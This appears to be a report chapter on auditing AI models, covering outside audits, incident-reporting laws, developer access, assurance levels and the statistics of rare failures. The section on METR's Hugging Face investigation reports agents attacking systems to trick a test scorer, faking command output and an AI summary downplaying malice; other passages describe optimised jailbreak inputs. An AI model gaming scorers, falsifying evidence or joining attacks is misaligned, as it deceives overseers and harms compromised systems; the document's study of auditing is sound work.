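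## Auditing a deployed model from outside

Most people who audit AI models have only black-box access, which means they can see what goes into a model and what comes out, but not the developer's records. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have still learned a lot this way, and a regulator could use the same methods on a developer that refuses to cooperate. The methods differ mainly in whether the auditor writes the inputs or collects what real users have already typed or published.

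### Scripted questions

In the simplest audit, the auditor asks the public product a list of questions, saves each answer and grades it against fixed criteria. The result is the share of answers with a given fault.

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large audit of this kind with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", and didn't choose them to provoke errors. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and some kind of problem in 81%. Sourcing was the most common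 significant problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%.

The headline figure depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Gemini did worst overall, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, because its sourcing was poor. But it did best on general factual accuracy, where journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14% of its answers, compared with 20% of ChatGPT's.

The 45% total also depends on the questions. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?", compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more easy questions would have produced a lower total, so the 45% applies to these 30 questions and not to all the news answers people receive. The test also differed from ordinary use because each question included a request to use a particular broadcaster's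 sources where possible, and because broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks. It is hard to know whether these changes made the answers better or worse.

Scripted questions work better for narrow systems. Wang and colleagues explain that an auditor of a task-specific system knows what the system is supposed to do and which inputs it will receive, so a test can cover its intended uses. A general-purpose model has no fixed task or bounded set of inputs, so no list of questions could cover everything people ask it. The EBU's questions, for example, don't show how the same assistants handle medical advice.

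Results also go out of date quickly. By the time the EBU published its report in October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a version of GPT-5 as the default in free ChatGPT. A similar test published by the BBC in February had found significant problems in 51% of answers. In the BBC's part of the EBU study, that share fell to 37%.

The study is indirect evidence of harm because it shows that the assistants often gave faulty answers, but not that anyone believed them or acted on them. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, so wrong answers probably mislead some readers. Estimating the harm would require knowing how many people asked, how many believed a wrong answer and what they did next.

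### Accounts that imitate users

A product may treat a teenager differently from an adult, or a new user differently from someone who has used it for months. To check, an auditor can open an account with an invented age and interests, behave as such a user would, and record what the product does.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, audited ChatGPT from outside. Its report *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes accounts created for three invented 13-year-olds: Bridget, who was depressed and suicidal; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who was interested in alcohol and drugs. CCDH sent the chatbot 20 prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported that to sign up, a new user only had to enter a birthdate showing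 they were at least 13.

CCDH's best-known number, that 53% of responses were harmful, came from the API, the interface that software developers use, rather than from these accounts. CCDH sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times and graded the 1,200 responses. An API request doesn't include the age on a ChatGPT account, so this part of the test couldn't show whether the product treated a declared 13-year-old more carefully. The 53% also covers only prompts about dangerous subjects, and most teenagers' conversations are presumably about something else.

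Other researchers have faced the same choice between realism and scale. A study in JAMA Network Open, summarised in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026), tested 25 consumer chatbots but used only 75 simulated conversations, an average of three each. It found that companion chatbots handled adolescent crises worse than general assistants did. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 scenarios, but it reached the chatbots through their APIs. For some popular companies, the researchers chose settings meant to approximate the free product, and an outsider can't confirm how closely they do.

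Running test accounts on a live platform takes a lot of work. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, covered four topics in one location over ten days. The researchers had to watch the accounts continuously, keep TikTok from banning them, and pay for computers that could analyse videos in real time. They acknowledge that each invented user had only one interest, unlike real teenagers, and that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

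Auditors who use a test account to pose as a child can establish only exposure, meaning what a real child in the same position could have seen, because no real child is involved who could be harmed.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor submits two versions of a request that differ in only one attribute, such as the applicant's name. If the decisions favour one version more often than the other, the attribute is the likely cause. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the method to labour economists, who sent out otherwise identical résumés under different names.

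Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied it to 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each. Within a pair, one applicant had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer don't affect the gap, so the calculation needs only the others:

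gap = (pairs where only the White name got a yes − pairs where only the Black name did) ÷ all pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the gap was (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier field experiment at 108 large companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results lose significance after a correction for the number of models tested.

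But Gao and colleagues tested only one way of asking, and other designs give different results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction. When a model ranked several candidates together, being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic difference, and possibly more. In one of their checks, changing the wording seemed to produce a large racial gap, but they found that they had put the Black and White names on different applications, and the gap vanished once they accounted for this.

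More realistic prompts can reveal bias that simple ones miss. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates to hiring prompts. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Removing names doesn't reliably remove bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised résumés set in Singapore and found that models could infer ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies. Men whose résumés suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background did better than women whose résumés suggested a Malay or Indian one.

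These studies don't necessarily contradict one another, because they used different models, prompts and groups. But a regulator couldn't rely on any one of them to clear a model for use in every hiring tool. The right test would use the tool itself with the employer's settings, but outsiders can rarely submit thousands of invented applicants to one. Gao and colleagues mention that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, a maker of hiring software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. Testing 14 models through their APIs can't show whether Workday's product discriminated against those applicants.

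A paired test comes closest to measuring harm of all the tests in which the auditor writes the inputs, because treating equal applicants unequally is itself the wrong the auditor is looking for. But its applicants are fictitious, so it can't be used to count the real people who lost jobs. To estimate that number, an auditor would need to know which employers use the model in this way and how many applications they give it.

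### Samples of published outputs

Sometimes the outputs of users' prompts are already online, so an auditor can classify a sample of them and extrapolate to the total. This method suited Grok's image editing unusually well in the winter of 2025–26 because Grok posted the pictures publicly on X.

CCDH estimated that Grok made roughly 4.6 million images between 29 December and 8 January, and took a random sample of 20,000. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million of the total. Of the sexualised images in the sample, 101 likely showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

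Two other groups took their own samples and got lower percentages. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, analysed 525,000 images for the New York Times. They used one AI model to detect women and another to classify whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images, most of them from before the peak.

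The samples are so large that the spread probably comes more from differing definitions than from chance. CCDH counted anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, including men and children. About 81% of the images in Bouchaud's "minimal attire" group showed women. Those images make up 43% of the whole sample, which is close to the Times figure.

None of these percentages measures how many people were harmed, because one woman may appear in a hundred images and other images may show people who don't exist. An AFP report carried by Space Daily noted that CCDH hadn't established how many of the images were made without the consent of the people in them. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, nevertheless described all 3 million as non-consensual. Some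 of the images certainly harmed someone. heise online's *Analyses* reports that CCDH's sample included recognisable actresses and politicians, as well as a student's selfie that Grok had digitally undressed and that was still online days later. Publishing these images was itself harmful to the people in them, so an auditor doesn't have to guess at later effects.

This method can also be fast. AI Forensics released its findings on 5 January, three days before X limited image creation to paying users. The method's main weakness is that it misses anything private. After X stopped Grok's public account from putting real people in bikinis, the Times found that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. A new sample of posts on X would have shown a big improvement but missed this private content.

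### Donated conversations

Most chatbot conversations are private, so researchers who want real ones have to ask users for them. A user can export a chat history, install a browser extension that records conversations, or accept free access to a chatbot in return for being studied. Researchers used the last approach to build WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT.

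Unlike scripted tests, donated conversations show which questions people actually ask and how a chatbot's behaviour changes over a long exchange. Researchers can also interview the donors, for example to ask whether someone followed a chatbot's bad medical advice and what happened, which is the closest an outsider can get to tracing harm from a private conversation.

People who donate their conversations aren't typical users. People are less likely to share conversations about a crime, an affair or a suicidal crisis, and they may delete the worst parts first. People who use a chatbot to harm others have no reason to volunteer. Suppose 0.15% of users have conversations about suicide, as OpenAI reported for a typical week, but these users are a quarter as likely as others to donate. Among 10,000 donors, researchers would find about four of them, instead of the 15 in a representative group.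 Donated conversations also contain details about friends and relatives who never agreed to take part.

### Reports from users and developers

Users can complain to the developer, to the platform where an output appears or, under some laws, to the state. Under the Illinois law, the state's emergency management agency must let both developers and the public report critical safety incidents, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A complaint can alert a regulator to a harm that nobody thought to test for, but only if the victim notices the harm and connects it to an AI model.

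Developers have stricter duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the American laws.

| Law | In force | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
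| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
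| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. In Illinois, a critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
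- the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Grok images wouldn't qualify, and neither would a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that encouraged one person's delusions. The break-in at Hugging Face would count only under the last heading, and even that is debatable. The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to a person's health and breaches of fundamental rights.

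Drug regulators have decades of experience with reports like these. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days, and patients and doctors can report directly. The FDA warns people not to calculate rates from these reports, because it doesn't know how many patients took each drug. Suppose drug A has 200 reports of liver damage and drug B has 50. If a million people took A and 100,000 took B, the reported rates are 2 and 5 per 10,000, so B looks more dangerous despite having fewer reports, though under-reporting could change that comparison.

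Illinois also doesn't require AI incident reports to include how many people used the model or how often. A report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. From 2029 the state will publish yearly summaries, but it will anonymise and combine the details.

Drug regulators partly get around the missing number by comparing types of report:

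signal = share of this product's reports that concern the problem ÷ the same share for all other products

Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 reports concern self-harm, or 5%, compared with 200 of 20,000, or 1%, for all other chatbots. The signal is the ratio of the two shares, which is 5. Calculating it doesn't require the number of users. A high value gives investigators somewhere to start, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot is dangerous, because a newspaper story or a lawsuit can produce a burst of similar reports. The method also needs many ordinary reports for comparison. The three American states ask developers only for extreme cases, so a regulator that wanted to use the method would have to collect milder complaints as well.

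### The legal position of researchers

Most of these methods can break a company's terms of service. AI companies commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, collect outputs automatically or give false information when they sign up, and a good audit may need all three. The usual penalty is a ban, which stops the researcher from repeating the test after the company claims to have fixed the problem. The fear of losing access may also discourage other researchers from starting an audit.

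Criminal liability is less likely for the simplest of these breaches, at least in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to use fake profiles to test job websites for discrimination, and a federal court concluded that breaking a public website's terms of service wasn't in itself a crime under the federal anti-hacking law. Civil suits are still possible. Conger and colleagues report that Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026, so CCDH was still defending its earlier research while it studied Grok.

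Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to public data for studying systemic risks. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes how the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch requested data under this rule to look for "nudify" apps. Apple's and Google's app stores made access fairly easy, while Meta attached burdensome rules. X refused in June 2025, with the same wording it has used to reject many other requests, and didn't answer a complaint. At the end of the year, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers access to public data. The rule covers only public data on platforms, so it wouldn't give researchers access to private conversations with a chatbot.

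Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for AI research in 2024, modelled on the protection many software companies give people who look for security flaws. Under the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts, and independent reviewers help to decide who qualifies. Independent review reduces the risk that criminals will pose as researchers, as does limiting the protection to people who report their findings responsibly.

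However, a company can waive only its own rights. In most countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, so a researcher can't legally test whether an image generator refuses to produce them. Only legislators can make an exception for such tests.

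## Auditing with the developer's cooperation

An outside auditor sees only what a product shows its users. If the developer cooperates, the auditor can also study the model's internals, read company records and question staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs this extra access and compares what auditors can do with each kind of access.

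| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Failures that a test question happens to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More failures, because the auditor can search for them more efficiently |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | Abilities that safety training has hidden |
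| White-box | Weights and internal activity, usually with fine-tuning | Failures that need unusual inputs, and evidence of what the model knows |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, internal test results, deployment details, help from staff | Causes of problems, and gaps in the company's own tests |

Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of white-box access, but a developer can also offer fine-tuning as an online service without sharing the model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

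A black-box test can prove that a model fails on some input, but not that it never fails, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with the weights can search for failures more effectively by calculating how each small change to an input would shift the output, then choosing the changes that make a harmful answer more likely. The resulting inputs often look like gibberish, so a person typing questions would almost never find them. Outsiders can sometimes use this method without the weights of the model they are testing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones.

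White-box access can also give some evidence that a failure is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. With only black-box access, the auditor has to collect conversations and look for pandering, but white-box access also lets them train a simple program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program can't do it, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. The program could miss information that is there, though, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

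Fine-tuning lets an auditor measure how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. This measurement matters most for open-weight models. It matters much less if nobody outside the company can alter the model, unless someone steals the weights.

Documents and data help auditors trace a problem to its source and decide where to look. For example, researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. An auditor who has read the company's test results can concentrate on what the company didn't test.

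Black-box tests remain useful even when the developer grants more access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because they show how a system would behave in practice. An attack that needs the weights may be irrelevant to a chatbot whose weights never leave the company. A regulator who cares mainly about ordinary users may learn more from testing the finished product, filters included, than from studying the model alone.

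Deeper access also creates a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on the premises. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. The remote option is hard to secure, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights from certain internal measurements.

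### Outcomes, models and processes

People use the word "audit" for three different examinations of an AI developer:

- In an outcome audit, the auditor establishes what harm has occurred.
- In a model audit, the auditor tests what the model can do or tends to do.
- In a process audit, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety plan.

Proposals for auditing frontier developers often focus on models and processes. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues start from an AI system's effects on the world and work backwards through their causes. They propose evaluations of the system itself and audits of security, deployment, training design and governance. They think auditors should find sources of risk before damage occurs, so none of these assessments consists of counting past harm.

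They also distinguish what a system can do with the tools it has from what it could do with tools it could obtain by itself. Their example is a model that can't add six-digit numbers but can browse the web and find a calculator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face similarly gained internet access by themselves, so an auditor who tested them only in isolation would have understated the danger.

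Model audit results are hard to apply to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to use test results to learn about anything beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together.

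A different weakness of process audits is that a company can pass by following a bad plan. Suppose a company's plan requires tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and forbids release above certain scores. An auditor repeats the tests, gets the same low scores and confirms that managers approved the release only after seeing them, so the company passes. After release, the chatbot advises people with eating disorders on how to fast for longer, and some of them end up in hospital. The company would fail an outcome audit, but it passed the process audit because its plan never mentioned eating disorders.

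OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which did well in the company's routine tests, came close to being a real case.

A process audit can also miss models that the process doesn't cover. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so an auditor checking release procedures would have had no reason to look at it.

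### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models that only its staff use. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
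|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
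| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; physical tests of hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs highly uncertain. In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the best anyone was doing and recommended it for frontier AI in general. They wanted the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon and expected that to be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't feasible yet, and they thought reaching them in 2027 would be possible only with a lot of investment.

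The lower levels mainly catch mistakes. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but they still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, auditors would account for the company's computing power to make sure it hadn't secretly trained a large model, so an audit this thorough would depend on counting compute.

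Their proposal covers harms such as addiction and self-harm as well as misuse and security. But their sample conclusions for the four levels concern dangerous capabilities, release procedures, secret training runs and forbidden fine-tuning. Moving up a level makes an auditor more certain that the company's claims are true, but it doesn't necessarily reveal how many people its product has hurt.

Because models change so often, Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state its assumptions, and they want its findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

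### Records of use

The most direct evidence of harm to users is often in conversations that the developer holds. There are too many for people to read, so developers use AI models to sort them into categories, such as requests for malware or signs of self-harm. OpenAI analysed its own traffic to estimate how many users show signs of suicidal planning. An auditor could check such an estimate by having people independently grade a random sample of conversations and comparing the results.

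Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, lets analysts study usage without opening individual conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and describes each group, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. The groups can reveal uses nobody thought to look for, such as a network of accounts producing spam. The minimum size protects privacy but also hides rare cases, such as one person trying to build a weapon.

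Developers also publish reports about misuse they have detected, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the cyberattack that used Claude Code. These reports are good evidence of what attackers do, but the developer chooses the cases and can't include misuse it failed to notice. The reports also rarely give the information needed to calculate a rate of misuse. An auditor with the underlying records could work out how many conversations the developer had searched and look for cases it had left out.

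*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Suppose 1,500 of a million users discuss suicide in a given week, and a classifier correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 of those users and 9,985 others. A reviewer who opened every flagged conversation would mostly be reading the private chats of people who hadn't mentioned suicide. Some users might stop asking about abuse or illness if they knew this could happen. Clio-style summaries reduce the number of conversations that people read, but a machine still has to process every conversation.

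Ansari includes monitoring in a taxonomy of 20 mechanisms for governing models in use. The mechanisms monitor what models do, verify claims about them (such as which model a company is running) and enforce limits. Fifteen of the 20 build on commercial technology that a major provider already has in production, though that doesn't mean a regulator could rely on it. The ratings involve some judgement. When a second person re-rated seven of the mechanisms, the two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two.

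Auditing works much less well when someone is trying to cheat. Ansari considers three levels of attacker capability and four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes the model or builds tools around it. A user can spread suspicious requests across many fake accounts. A deployer can lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes the model can remove its built-in limits, although controls on the surrounding platform may remain.

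Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against a highly capable deployer with the resources of a state. Usage records would therefore be of little use against a government that runs its own model and wants to hide what it is doing, but they are a reasonable basis for auditing companies that mostly comply.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of what auditors can learn from temporary access after an incident. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR (2026), OpenAI planned a single visit from 29 to 31 July but invited the investigators back twice in August. In early August, the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and ran more experiments. In mid-August, they received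 a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out that the earlier data was incomplete.

They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, explains that they used this reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. The most common motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could trick it. An auditor with only black-box access couldn't have discovered this.

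Agents had also altered some of the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, they had deliberately faked the output of a command. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no successful changes to the master copies. More careful agents might alter evidence in ways an auditor would miss.

The investigators had so little time that they relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the breach, and at least one AI-written summary played down an agent's plainly malicious act. They couldn't question or run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

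METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI supplied model usage that METR valued at roughly $400,000. Redwood Research disclosed that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report noted otherwise.

The scope was a bigger limitation. Besides the narrow range of dates, the agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised the systems they entered, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did and why, but they couldn't measure the damage or judge whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures, so the investigation was much narrower than an outcome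 audit or a process audit.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, and would prefer that independent researchers do this or at least review the company's work. In October 2026 METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

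### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so they could work inside the company without waiting for an incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made the same promise. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI supported "editorial independence".

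Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

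Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

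This is a clear improvement on earlier terms. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. For its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could choose which non-public evidence the report included.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, but in mid-October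 that work was still at an early stage.

Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits to METR. The ban on customer data protects users, but it also prevents METR from reading customers' conversations to see what harm the models have done. METR is therefore much better placed to audit Anthropic's models and processes than outcomes for the public. Aggregate summaries like Clio's might provide some of the missing information, if Anthropic shares them.

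UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic, unlike a bank, can ask its inspectors to leave.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models, which is the kind of white-box work that Casper and colleagues wanted. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims:

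- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use concerns what models have already done at work, so Apollo has to do more than test them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

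In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI is giving each group the access it thinks a particular assessment needs, which is less than an employee would have. That access could still be enough to test Apollo's four claims, but an evaluator with a fixed list of questions is less likely to come across a problem that nobody thought to list.

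Access to staff is also restricted. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Employees may also be nervous about talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees before it signed these agreements, and that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

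All these arrangements are voluntary. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter on standards for independent evaluation that urged companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether California should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators.

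## How precisely an audit can measure harm

Even an auditor with an employee's access can examine only a sample of what a model does. A sample is enough to measure common faults. If an auditor grades 2,700 randomly chosen answers and finds problems in 45% of them, the true rate is probably within two percentage points of 45%. Rare faults are much harder to measure, and a service with hundreds of millions of users can still produce many of them.

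### What a clean test shows

Suppose an auditor sends a model n prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails on each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean test is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

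When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

When an audit finds no failures, it sets a 95% upper bound on the model's failure rate. A model with a rate above that bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of audits of the same size. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

If an audit runs 10,000 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still produce 300,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to one in ten million takes 30 million prompts without a failure, and the same service could still fail 100 times a day. Matching aviation's limit of one in a billion by this method alone would take three billion prompts without a failure.

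The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every failure. In large tests the grader is usually another AI model, and if it catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. A grader that also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms in a test of 10,000 prompts, and someone has to check those ten before the auditor can report no failures.

The bound also holds only for prompts like the ones in the test. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had an AI model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model that would answer them. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, had an estimated one-in-8-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 28% chance with the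 worst rewording. Estimates as low as one in 8 million are very rough, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

Asking each question only once is also misleading, because a model's answers vary. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model chose the most likely word at each step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, also scored 1.6% on the first test but only 64% on the second. A test with one answer per question would have rated the two models equally safe.

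### Estimating rare failures

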